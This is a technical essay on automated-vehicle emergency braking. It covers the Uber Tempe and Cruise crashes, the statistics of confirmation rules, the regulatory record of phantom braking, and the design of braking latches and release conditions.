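Uber's design relied on the operator to act during the second in which the software suppressed braking. IEEE Spectrum reported that the system alerted her when the suppression began, but according to the NTSB, the system gave no alert until the suppression had ended.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. She had been looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving during the whole trip.

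The agency determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. In a test at the site four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away. He was driving slowly and knew what to look for, so the test shows that Herzberg was visible but not how soon an ordinary driver would have noticed her.

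The investigators also listed contributing factors. Uber had not adequately assessed the risks, supervised its operators or dealt with automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's transport department had not sufficiently overseen automated vehicle testing.

According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's test group had no formal safety plan and no separate manager for operational safety. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators in each car to one, which removed the person who might have noticed that the driver was looking at a phone. The group had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. When it did, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, it sometimes found operators looking at their phones. Between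 April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, so it had reason to doubt that operators were paying the attention its emergency design depended on.

Prosecutors first charged the operator with negligent homicide (ABC15, *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

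The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system active. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

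Volvo was testing its own product, however, and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. An impact below 10 mph also implies that the system slowed the car by more than 30 mph, but the NTSB lists the system's maximum speed reduction as 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. Thatcham Research, a British organization, provided better support by recreating the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

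### What Uber changed

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two people in each car. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had shortened the braking suppression in stages and then removed it. The system now braked in an emergency even when braking could only reduce the force of an impact. Uber had also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and the two companies agreed which system would have priority over the brakes.

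Uber reported that removing the suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. That is weak evidence that the same would hold on faster roads, because by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Under the new limits, a car needs about 11 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 32 metres from 45 mph, so at the lower speed it can delay braking until an object is close and the evidence is clearer.

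When the investigators asked what difference the changes would have made in Tempe, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that the new software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It began to brake more than 4 seconds before that time, which would have left the car at least 78 metres to stop, enough for moderate braking at about 2.6 metres per second squared.

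The replay was not independent, because Uber ran it on its own software after its engineers had had six months to study this exact case. The investigators do not describe any outside check. The replay also provides little evidence about whether keeping an object's history across labels helps. The new version included other improvements and recognized Herzberg correctly from far away, so its success may not have depended on that change. A more informative test would feed the original sequence of wrong labels into the new path prediction and measure when the car would begin to brake.

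## How much evidence should it take to start braking?

Uber's software delayed braking for one second while it checked whether a hazard was real. A more common approach is a confirmation rule, which sets how many detections the system needs within a given number of frames before it acts.

### Three in a row or two in four

At ten frames a second, a braking rule might require detections in three consecutive frames, or it might require two detections within any four consecutive frames. A pedestrian detected in every other frame, starting with the first, never satisfies the first rule but satisfies the second at the third frame.

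Detections are rarely so regular. If the detector finds her in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the average wait for three in a row is

(1 − p³) ÷ (p³ × (1 − p)) frames.

If braking requires three detections in a row, the average wait is 3.7 frames for a pedestrian detected in 90 per cent of frames. For one detected in half of them, it is 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres. Requiring two detections within four frames reduces these averages to 2.2 and 4.3 frames. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, the three-in-a-row rule still hasn't been met after one second in 49 per cent of encounters, compared with 3.5 per cent for the two-in-four rule.

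The quicker rule causes more false alarms. Suppose a ghost appears in 1 per cent of frames, again independently, which gives 360 ghost frames an hour. The chance that the next two frames also contain a ghost is 0.01 × 0.01, so three in a row occurs about 0.04 times an hour, or once in 28 hours of driving. The chance of at least one more ghost in the next three frames is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, so two in four occurs about 11 times an hour.

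These rates assume every ghost falls on the same spot in the car's path. If each ghost fell at random on one of ten spots, and the rule counted only detections on the same spot, two in four would occur about once an hour and three in a row once in 2,800 hours. Requiring detections to match in position therefore removes many random ghosts without delaying braking for a real pedestrian, as long as the matching allows for the pedestrian's movement and the detector's position error.

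### When errors repeat

Correlation between frames changes both the waits and the false alarms. With the correlation of 0.8 used earlier, a ghost in one frame is followed by another with probability 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.8. Ghosts still appear in 1 per cent of frames, but they are grouped into about 71 separate episodes an hour. Of these, 57 last at least two frames and 46 last at least three. The strict rule cut false alarms by a factor of about 300 when frames were independent, but with this correlation it cuts them by only a fifth.

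| Case | Three in a row | Two in any four |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian found in alternate frames | never | 3 frames |
| Found in 90% of frames, independent | 3.7 frames | 2.2 frames |
| Found in 50% of frames, independent | 14 frames | 4.3 frames |
| Found in 50% of frames, correlation 0.8 | 10.7 frames | 8.2 frames |
| Ghost in 1% of frames, independent | 0.04 alarms an hour | 11 alarms an hour |
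| Ghost in 1% of frames, correlation 0.8 | 46 alarms an hour | 57 alarms an hour |

A real pedestrian's detections also cluster, so the three-in-a-row rule confirms her sooner. The two-in-four rule takes longer, because much of the wait is now for the first detection, which no confirmation rule can speed up.

With a correlation of only 0.1, three ghosts in a row occur almost four times an hour, about 100 times as often as with independent frames. An engineer who cubes the single-frame ghost rate will therefore badly underestimate how often the car brakes for nothing. Running the detector at 30 frames a second doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring frames are then more alike and each adds less evidence.

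Many false detections on real roads probably last longer than one frame. According to NHTSA, many of the drivers who complained of unexpected slowing in Tesla cars reported sunny conditions with shadows on the road. A shadow stays in place as the car approaches, so if it causes a false detection in one frame, it may cause another in the next.

### How sure is sure enough

Hitting a pedestrian is far worse than braking for nothing, so a car should brake well before it is certain. Let P be the probability that the pedestrian is real and in danger, H the harm that braking now would prevent if she is, and C the harm that braking would do if she is not. If the choice is between braking now and not braking at all, braking is better when

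P × H > (1 − P) × C.

If hitting her is 2,000 times as bad as braking hard needlessly, the car should brake hard whenever P is above about 0.05 per cent.

Even with a threshold this low, confirmation can still be useful, because ghosts can outnumber real hazards by a wide margin. Suppose a pedestrian whom the car would otherwise hit appears once in 100 hours of driving, and ghosts have the independent rates above. With 360 ghost frames an hour, only about one single-frame detection in 36,000 is real, which is far below the threshold. Requiring detections in two of four frames produces 11 false alarms an hour, so about one alarm in 1,100 is real, or 0.09 per cent, just enough to justify hard braking. After three detections in a row, P is about 22 per cent.

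With a correlation of 0.8, three detections in a row indicate a real pedestrian only about once in 4,600 times, which no longer justifies hard braking. Braking hard would then require evidence whose errors have a different cause, such as a detection from another kind of sensor. All these figures are invented, and the ratio of 2,000 is a value judgement that a manufacturer would have to defend. Any confirmation rule implies such a ratio, even if the designer did not choose one explicitly.

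### Waiting only while there is room

The formula leaves out a third option, which is to wait for another frame. Waiting costs little when the pedestrian is far away. If a car travels at speed v and can brake at a rate a, the time it can wait before it must brake fully is

spare time = time to collision − v ÷ (2a).

At 50 km/h, with braking of 7 metres per second squared, the second term is about 1 second. For the woman 30 metres ahead, time to collision is 2.2 seconds, so the car can wait for about 1.2 seconds, or 11 frames. At 20 metres it can wait for four frames, and at 15 metres it can't wait for even one. These figures ignore brake delay, which shortens the available time further.

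A confirmation rule can therefore be strict at long range and loosen as the time to collision shrinks. With 1.2 seconds to spare, the car has no reason to brake hard on two detections when a third would reduce false alarms so much. But if the pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, braking on the first detection would stop the car about a metre short of her. If the car waits for a second consecutive detection, it hits her at less than 6 km/h. If it waits for a third, two-tenths of a second after the first, it hits her at about 17 km/h.

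A fixed limit on time to collision cannot leave enough room to stop at every speed. The emergency controller that Ganiuly and colleagues simulated braked when the time to collision fell to 1.2 seconds. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking then can stop in time from about 60 km/h but not from 100 km/h, where it would need to start 2 seconds before the collision.

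With a falling threshold, a false detection that first appears close to the car triggers the hardest braking on the least evidence. A designer might therefore lower the threshold most at low speed, where unnecessary braking does less harm. In Automotive IQ's *Are We There Yet?* (about 2016), Andy Whydell of the parts supplier ZF TRW gives a low-speed example, saying he might brake more aggressively if a camera detected a pedestrian stepping out in front of the car.

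*Enhancing Pedestrian Safety Through Automated Emergency Steering* (Tolksdorf, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test car that predicts where a pedestrian may be at each future moment, with a probability for each position and heading. If the car's planned path would lead to a collision, the software generates a set of braking and steering manoeuvres, estimates the risk of each and of continuing as planned, and chooses the option with the least risk. The researchers tested the car with real hardware and report that accounting for uncertainty was safer than using a risk measure that ignored it.

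The design replaces a fixed braking threshold but still needs confirmation. The software predicts a pedestrian's movement only after the perception system has reported her, so a late or flickering report still delays the calculation. In the tests, a human driver worked the accelerator and brake during normal driving, and the software took over the brakes only to make an emergency stop.

### Acting in stages

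A car can respond to a possible pedestrian in stages. It can release the throttle, then prepare the brakes by raising the fluid pressure until the pads sit close to the discs, then brake gently, and finally brake hard. The early stages require less evidence because they do little harm if the detection is false. Whydell describes this approach with two sensors. When one sensor detects a pedestrian, he might prepare the brakes or apply a first level of braking while waiting for the second to confirm, because any loss of speed helps if the pedestrian is real.

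A braking system can combine the two confirmation rules in the same way. The next table shows one possible scheme and its false-alarm rates when ghosts appear independently in 1 per cent of frames.

| Evidence | Response | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | Release the throttle and prepare the brakes | 360 an hour |
| Two in any four frames | Brake at 2 m/s², or hard if there is no time to wait | 11 an hour |
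| Three in a row | Brake as hard as the distance requires | 0.04 an hour |

With a false alarm every ten seconds, the car's response to a single detection has to be too slight for passengers to notice. If releasing the throttle slows the car at 0.5 metres per second squared, doing so for one frame reduces its speed by 0.05 metres per second. If preparing the brakes makes them act a tenth of a second sooner, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops 1.4 metres shorter.

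Gentle braking also gives the detector more time. If the car 30 metres from the woman holds its speed, it can wait 1.2 seconds before it must brake fully. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared from the start, it can wait 1.9 seconds, because it approaches her more slowly and needs less distance to stop. The extra 0.7 seconds give the detector seven more frames to confirm or reject the detection.

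If the pedestrian is a false detection, the car will have slowed by 14 km/h (almost 9 mph) by the end of those 1.9 seconds. That is close to the 10 to 20 mph slowdowns that Tesla drivers complained about, so even gentle braking needs a limit on how long it can continue without confirmation.

Staged responses are already in use. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler about its trucks, lists three levels of response, which are a warning by light or sound, partial braking and full braking. The agency asked for the system's criteria for entering and leaving each level, its required false-alarm rate, and its receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real hazards detected against the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm as the threshold varies. With that curve, investigators could judge whether Daimler had chosen a poor threshold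 or had a detector for which no threshold would work well.

Staging also affects how much testing a system needs. Whydell says that a function with little braking authority requires less validation, while one with high authority must be tested over many miles and scenarios. That makes gentle braking on weak evidence easier to justify before launch than hard braking on the same evidence. His account is a supplier's description of its own practice, and the article contains no supporting measurements.

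### What three safeguards achieved in simulation

Ganiuly and colleagues tested a confirmation rule together with two other changes to their simulated controllers. The rule allowed emergency braking only after an obstacle had appeared in at least three consecutive frames. It reduced false emergency braking by 63.7 per cent when the researchers inserted phantom obstacles. If that reduction applied equally to the highway runs, the share with false braking would have fallen from 41.8 to about 15 per cent.

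The result depends on which phantoms were chosen. Most of those that had triggered braking on the highway were very brief, and a three-frame rule is best at removing brief phantoms. A shadow or a bridge that was misdetected for a full second would pass the rule. The paper also does not report how much the rule by itself delayed braking for real obstacles, so readers cannot weigh that delay against the benefit of strict confirmation.

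The second safeguard limited how quickly the braking command could change. It eliminated oscillation in 78.5 per cent of the affected runs and reduced average jerk by 41.2 per cent, which would bring it from 2.7 times its normal value to about 1.6 times. The researchers don't say what the limit was. Its value matters because a limit as strict as Uber's in Tempe can delay hard braking for too long.

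The third safeguard slowed the car whenever perception became unstable. In the highway runs in which the car ahead vanished, it reduced the collision rate from 27.3 to 9.4 per cent. Average travel time rose by 6.8 per cent, which would add about two minutes to a half-hour trip. This is staged braking with flicker as the weak evidence. Inconsistent detections are enough to slow the car, even when the system cannot determine whether the obstacle is there. A detector that steadily misses a pedestrian would not trigger the safeguard.

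With all three safeguards on, collisions across all scenarios fell by 68.9 per cent and false emergency braking fell by 54.1 per cent. The confirmation rule alone reduced false emergency braking by more, 63.7 per cent. The other safeguards may have caused some extra braking, or the two figures may cover different sets of runs. Either way, a designer could not simply add up the separate effects and would need to test the safeguards together as well as individually.

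### The record of phantom braking

The case for requiring more evidence is based on the consequences of braking for nothing, on which US regulators have collected many reports. The largest case concerns emergency braking in Honda's CR-V and Accord. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints when it upgraded the investigation in April 2024 to an engineering analysis, its second and more detailed stage. With duplicates removed, reports from all sources included 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles* reported that the investigation covered 2.99 million vehicles and that Honda knew of 1,991 possibly related reports.

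Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Many of the customers said that dealers could not reproduce the braking or had told them it was normal. Both accounts could be true. For example, a false detection that depends on the angle of the sun might never occur during a dealer's test drive, and the dealer would find no broken part.

NHTSA opened similar analyses of two smaller groups of cars: the Honda Insight and Passport, and the 2019 Volkswagen Atlas. Both analyses are titled *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*. The table compares these cases with the Daimler and Tesla investigations and with an investigation of robotaxis made by Zoox, which Amazon owns.

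| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports | Crashes | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | 2.99 million | 1,294 complaints to the agency | 47 | apparently open |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | apparently open |
| Volkswagen Atlas | 101,066 | 187 | 1 | apparently open |
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | apparently open |
| Tesla Model 3 and Y | 695,000 | about 25,900 | 0 | closed in June 2026 without a recall |
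| Zoox robotaxis | 258 | 4 | 4 | closed in March 2025 with a recall |

The agency does not appear to have published a closing notice or a recall for any of the first four investigations. *Honda Engineering Analysis EA25002* (2025), a page on a car-complaint website, still listed the Insight and Passport case as pending. The letter to Daimler shows that the truck investigation was active in April 2026.

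Most of the crashes counted are only alleged, and a crash that followed braking may have had other causes. The crash rates still differ by more than chance is likely to explain. Daimler's trucks have about 10 reported crashes per 100,000 vehicles, compared with 1.6 for the CR-V and Accord. Trucks cover many more miles a year than cars, which could account for much of the gap.

None of these figures gives the chance that one false activation causes a crash, because most activations probably go unreported. The Tesla case comes closest. If none of n independent events ends in a crash, the true crash rate is, by a standard rule, below 3 ÷ n with 95 per cent confidence. For 25,900 incidents, that limit is about one in 8,600. It does not apply to full emergency braking or to a car without a driver.

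Complaints are also a poor measure of how often false braking occurs. NHTSA found that complaints about Tesla rose around the time of a recall, the opening of its inquiry and media reports. They later fell to 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 up to the closing date. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce false braking, which may explain part of the decline. In the notice, NHTSA does not say whether the updates made the cars slower to react to real hazards.

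The Daimler case provides better evidence that false braking depends on design. NHTSA compared four emergency braking systems fitted to the trucks. Three versions of Detroit Assurance had similar failure rates, while Wabco's OnGuard had a significantly lower rate of claims on the same models and model years. Similar trucks on similar roads should encounter similar bridges and road plates, so some of the false braking was probably avoidable. The notice does not report how often OnGuard missed real hazards, which would help show whether it had a better detector or simply a stricter threshold.

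### Robotaxis that brake too hard

In the Zoox case, the vehicles braked for people who were really there. The investigation began in May 2024 after two crashes in which motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox vehicles and were hurt (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reported four crashes in all, three with injuries. According to NHTSA's recall notice (2025), the vehicles might brake hard unexpectedly when, for example, a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Zoox had updated its driverless vehicles by 7 November 2024.

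A stricter confirmation rule would not have helped, because more frames would only have confirmed that the motorcyclist and the cyclist existed. The software needed to estimate more accurately whether either was on a collision course and whether braking would make matters worse. Hard braking raises the closing speed of a motorcyclist approaching from behind. A vehicle with rear-facing sensors can include that risk in C, the harm from needless braking, and require more evidence when someone is close behind.

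Sudden braking can also injure people inside the vehicle without a collision. The technology site TechCrunch obtained workplace injury records for test drivers of Waymo and Zoox vehicles. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. According to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, one Waymo driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after unexplained braking, and Zoox drivers described abrupt stops for debris that did not exist. Some Zoox test drivers said the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026.

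Both companies pointed to the distance they had driven, tens of millions of miles for Waymo and millions for Zoox. The injury rate per mile is therefore low, though the records cover only employees, not paying passengers. Some of the braking was justified. SlashGear reports that another Waymo driver took 175 days off after the car braked hard for children in its path. If the car had started to brake gently on its first weak evidence of the children, it might have avoided hitting them without hurting the driver.

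## How is braking held, and what may release it?

Once a car starts braking for a pedestrian, its software has to decide at every tick whether to continue. A latch is a stored state, such as braking, that persists until the car meets a stated release condition, so a missed frame doesn't end the braking by itself. The release condition then matters most, because a poor one can release the brake while the pedestrian is still in front of the car, or keep the car stopped in traffic for a hazard that never existed.

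### A braking state machine

Engineers often write this logic as a state machine, a list of states and the conditions for moving between them. The version below has five states, and its numbers are only examples. The "zone" is the area where the pedestrian could be now, given her last detected position and how far she could have walked since.

```
CLEAR      drive normally
  one detection in or near the path            -> SUSPECTED

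SUSPECTED  release the throttle, prepare the brakes
  two detections in the last four frames       -> BRAKING
  one detection and no time to wait            -> BRAKING
  four misses in a row                         -> CLEAR

BRAKING    store the zone, brake through any gaps
  speed is zero                                -> HOLDING
  sensors show zone and path empty for 0.5 s   -> RELEASED

HOLDING    keep the brakes on at standstill
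  possible contact with a person               -> stay, call a human
  sensors show zone and path empty for 1 s     -> RELEASED

RELEASED   brakes off; from standstill, no faster than 1 m/s
  one detection in the path                    -> BRAKING
  car has passed the zone                      -> CLEAR
```

Within each state, the software checks the conditions from top to bottom, so a car that may have touched someone stays where it is even if the road ahead looks empty.

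In the earlier example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second was 12 metres from a standing pedestrian and detected her only in alternate frames. Without memory, it hit her at 19 km/h. With this state machine, the first detection moves the car to SUSPECTED, and the second, two frames and 2 metres later, moves it to BRAKING. The latch keeps the brakes on through every later gap in detection, so the car, decelerating at 6 metres per second squared, stops in another 8.3 metres, about 1.7 metres short of the pedestrian.

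That margin is thin because the force of real brakes builds up gradually. With the time constant of 0.2 seconds used earlier, steady braking takes 10.2 metres instead of 8.3. Adding the first 2 metres gives 12.2 metres, so the car would hit her at about 6 km/h. If preparing the brakes in SUSPECTED halved the time constant, the car would stop after a total of 11.3 metres.

The latch fixes the decision to brake, but the braking force can still vary. If the detector last found the pedestrian 8 metres ahead, and the wheel sensors show that the car has travelled 2 metres since, the controller can calculate how hard to brake over the remaining 6.

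Storing a zone also avoids a problem with long coasting, in which the predicted position moves out of the lane although the pedestrian has stopped in it. During the 1.7 seconds of braking, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second could move 2.3 metres to either side. The car has to account for all of that area before it releases the brakes.

### Why a missed detection is weak evidence

Hard braking is worth starting, and worth continuing, while the probability that a pedestrian is ahead exceeds the limit of about 0.05 per cent from the previous section. Before the first detection this probability is close to zero, and a few detections raise it above the limit. After confirmation it may be 99 per cent, and only a great deal of contrary evidence will bring it back below the limit.

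Suppose the detector finds the pedestrian in half of all frames when she is there, and reports something in 5 per cent of frames when she is not. Each miss multiplies the odds that she is there by 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. Five misses in a row reduce the probability from 99 per cent to 80. Reducing it to 0.05 per cent takes about 19 misses, or 1.9 seconds, which is longer than the whole stop. More misses are needed if several in a row have the same cause.

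Seeing the space empty is much stronger evidence that the pedestrian has left. With the lidar grid used earlier, about 240 pulses would hit a standing pedestrian 12 metres away. A pulse that returns from the road or a wall behind her position must have passed through that position. If nearly all of the pulses do this, she has left. A pulse that doesn't return is only weak evidence, because a dark coat may have absorbed it.

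Lidar software can therefore classify each part of the zone as occupied, free or unknown. A list of detected objects doesn't separate free from unknown, because a pedestrian is missing from the list both when the lidar measures something beyond the spot where she was last detected and when it has no data about that spot. A camera can also provide evidence that the spot is free if it shows a kerb or lane marking that she would have hidden.

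The view has to reach down to the road surface, because pulses that pass a metre above the ground show that nobody is standing there, but someone could be lying there. The car's body also hides the area under it and close to its bumper, which remains unknown however clear the road ahead appears.

### Comparing release rules

The next table applies five release rules to the 12-metre example. For the rule with a lower score threshold, it uses the pedestrian (average detection score 0.55) and the rubbish bag (0.45) from the earlier discussion of noise.

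| Release rule | With a real pedestrian | With a false detection |
|---|---|---|
| Timer, 1 second after braking starts | Releases at 4 m/s with 3 m left | Slows the car by 6 m/s |
| Five clear frames in a row | Releases too early in 21% of stops if half of frames miss her | Brakes for half a second after the ghost disappears |
| Score below 0.3, after entry at 0.5 | Loses her in 0.6% of frames instead of 31% | Still sees the bag as a pedestrian in 93% of frames |
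| Standstill | Stops, then drives at her | Stops completely, then drives on |
| Zone and path observed empty | Holds until she has left | Releases quickly if a sensor can see the space |

A timer is predictable and limits how long a false detection can keep the brakes on, but its length doesn't depend on where the pedestrian is. In the example, the car would reach her three-quarters of a second after the timer ran out unless it started braking again.

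If the brake releases after five clear frames in a row, a flickering detector can release it while the pedestrian is still in the car's path. The stop lasts 1.7 seconds, or 17 frames. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of missing the pedestrian in each frame, the chance of at least five misses in a row during the stop is about 21%. The car then needs two detections in four frames to brake again, which takes 0.43 seconds on average. If the release comes half a second into the stop, the car is still moving at 7 metres per second. It covers 3 metres during the average wait and hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h.

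If misses are independent, requiring ten clear frames before releasing the brake reduces the chance of an early release to 0.4 per cent. With a correlation of 0.8 between frames, the ten-frame rule releases the brake early in 24 per cent of stops, and the five-frame rule in 56 per cent. A longer count therefore gives little protection against persistent misses.

Time to collision is also a poor basis for releasing the brakes. A rule that releases them when time to collision rises above a limit makes them chatter, as in the earlier example. It would also release the brakes of every car that has stopped in time, because time to collision is infinite at standstill.

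Standstill is a reasonable point to change state, because the car then has time to gather more evidence. But releasing the brakes just because the car has stopped is dangerous, since the pedestrian it stopped for may still be in front of it.

### Hysteresis in a work-zone detector

The lower score threshold in the table is an example of hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold to enter a state than to remain in it. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (Martinez-Sanchez, Maquiling and colleagues, 2026) applies hysteresis to recognising roadworks. Its system combines a camera detector for cones, signs and workers with a second model that judges whether the whole scene looks like a construction site, producing a confidence between 0 and 1. The system enters its work-zone states at 0.70 and leaves them at 0.45, so it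 stays in them if confidence dips from 0.75 to 0.50.

The researchers added the components one at a time. F1 combines the share of reported work zones that are real with the share of real work zones that the system finds.

| Configuration | F1 | False alarms an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector alone | 76.9% | 12.3 |
| With the scene check | 85.6% | 7.8 |
| With hysteresis as well | 89.4% | 5.1 |
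| With smoothing as well | 91.2% | 4.2 |

Hysteresis thus removed about a third of the remaining false alarms while F1 rose. The totals are less certain than the direction of the change, because the paper's results imply different F1 scores. Elsewhere it gives the finished system an F1 of 0.87 and 2.6 false alarms an hour. For 490 annotated sequences, it says the system found 96.5 per cent of work zones and 68.7 per cent of its reports were correct, which gives an F1 of about 0.80.

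Two thresholds on a smoothed confidence score protect well against partial dips, but a complete loss of detection can end the state as fast as it began. The smoothing formula gives the new frame a weight of 0.3 and the previous average a weight of 0.7. If confidence jumps from 0 to 1, the average passes the upper threshold of 0.70 in the fourth frame. If confidence drops from 1 to 0, the average falls below the lower threshold of 0.45 in the third frame. Three frames last 0.2 seconds at the system's 15 frames a second.

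That may be acceptable for roadworks, where the output informs a speed limit. The system's recorded entry into the "inside" state was off by 4.7 seconds on average, partly because it is unclear where a work zone begins. Emergency braking must start faster and needs a longer memory, so a designer could use the same principle with different values.

### Release in a research controller and in UN rules

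Few manufacturers publish the conditions under which their emergency braking releases. NHTSA asked Daimler for these criteria in a letter. Some research designs come close to a checked release without using a latch. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used one such design, a braking controller, to test a way of saving computing power. The controller calculates the deceleration needed to stop short of each object in the car's path and takes the largest. If that value is below 1 metre per second squared, the car keeps its speed. From 1 it decelerates, and from 3.5 it brakes hard.

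The software first searches a low-resolution version of the camera image. It then re-examines at higher resolution the detections that justify the current braking and the places where a missed object would call for harder braking. It finds those places by adding hypothetical objects to its list and checking whether the action changes.

Suppose the car is braking hard for an object, and the closer look shows that the object isn't there. The software then considers a gentler action, but before settling on one, it checks the additional places on the road that the car would drive into if it released the brake.

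Pham and colleagues tested this on 155 simulated routes, with three runs of each. The car began braking hard unnecessarily 3.07 times per run, compared with 3.97 when the software searched the whole image at the higher resolution. On recorded drives, the selective method's detection rate for episodes that required braking was 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points lower. The controller chooses its action from the current list of objects, so braking still stops if the software loses the pedestrian at both resolutions. A latch and this kind of check would complement each other.

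UN Regulation 157 has a release rule for automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists. The regulation requires the system to carry out an emergency manoeuvre "in case of an imminent collision risk" (Law Insider, *Emergency Manoeuvre*). WordDisk's *Collision avoidance features* defines the risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent the collision. Under paragraph 5.3.3 of the regulation, the system may end the manoeuvre only if the imminent risk has disappeared or the driver has deactivated the system.

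This rule rightly ties brake release to the risk itself rather than to a timer, so a missed detection should not be enough to release the brakes. But it doesn't state what evidence shows that the risk has disappeared, and software can judge that only from its sensors.

The definition also allows an emergency manoeuvre to end while the car still has to brake. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 9 metres ahead. It needs to decelerate at 5.6 metres per second squared to stop in time, so the risk is imminent. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, then after 0.6 seconds it is moving at 6.3 metres per second with 4 metres left. The deceleration it needs has fallen below 5 metres per second squared, so the risk no longer counts as imminent under the definition. If the car released its brakes at that point, it would hit the stopped vehicle about 0.6 seconds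 later. A designer therefore has to treat the end of the manoeuvre as a handover to ordinary braking, which needs its own latch.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows what can happen when a car stops for a person but lacks an adequate rule for when to stay stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

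The main account comes from the company itself. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and much of its analysis is redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two documents and examined their conclusions. He advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible.

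Times in the table are relative to the moment when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 s | The software begins to track the pedestrian |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 s | The track drops out, and later detections come and go |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead |
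| −0.3 s | The software labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 s | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car moves off again |
| 5.8 s | A fault in the wheel-speed readings triggers another stop |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest |

The software had tracked the woman steadily for more than half a minute but lost her within a second of the Nissan's impact. It eventually braked because something occupied the space in front of the car, but it did not connect that object to the pedestrian it had been tracking. Koopman describes this as consistent with the software forgetting a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away.

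Earlier braking might have prevented the second impact. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian entirely if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before that impact, when she landed in its lane. That leaves no time for any confirmation rule. A car that had responded to the Nissan's impact would have had another 2.1 seconds, but Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even then, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure.

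### A stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

After the impact, the software had to choose between an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is, and a gentler response that moves it to the edge of the road. The choice depended on which part of the car had been hit, which the collision software inferred from the tracked positions of nearby objects just before the impact.

The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar at that moment. Only a raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane, and detections of her had been inconsistent. Her stored position was beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

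The car was already in the outermost lane, where such a manoeuvre is supposed to end. But the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the position as a stopping place. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping, to find another place to stop. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent ruled out the flickering class label as a cause of this movement. The collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so the correct label would have made no difference. The movement happened because the software lost her position. Lost positions were also the problem in Tempe, where they prevented the software from predicting a path. Exponent found no failed hardware or software component that could have contributed.

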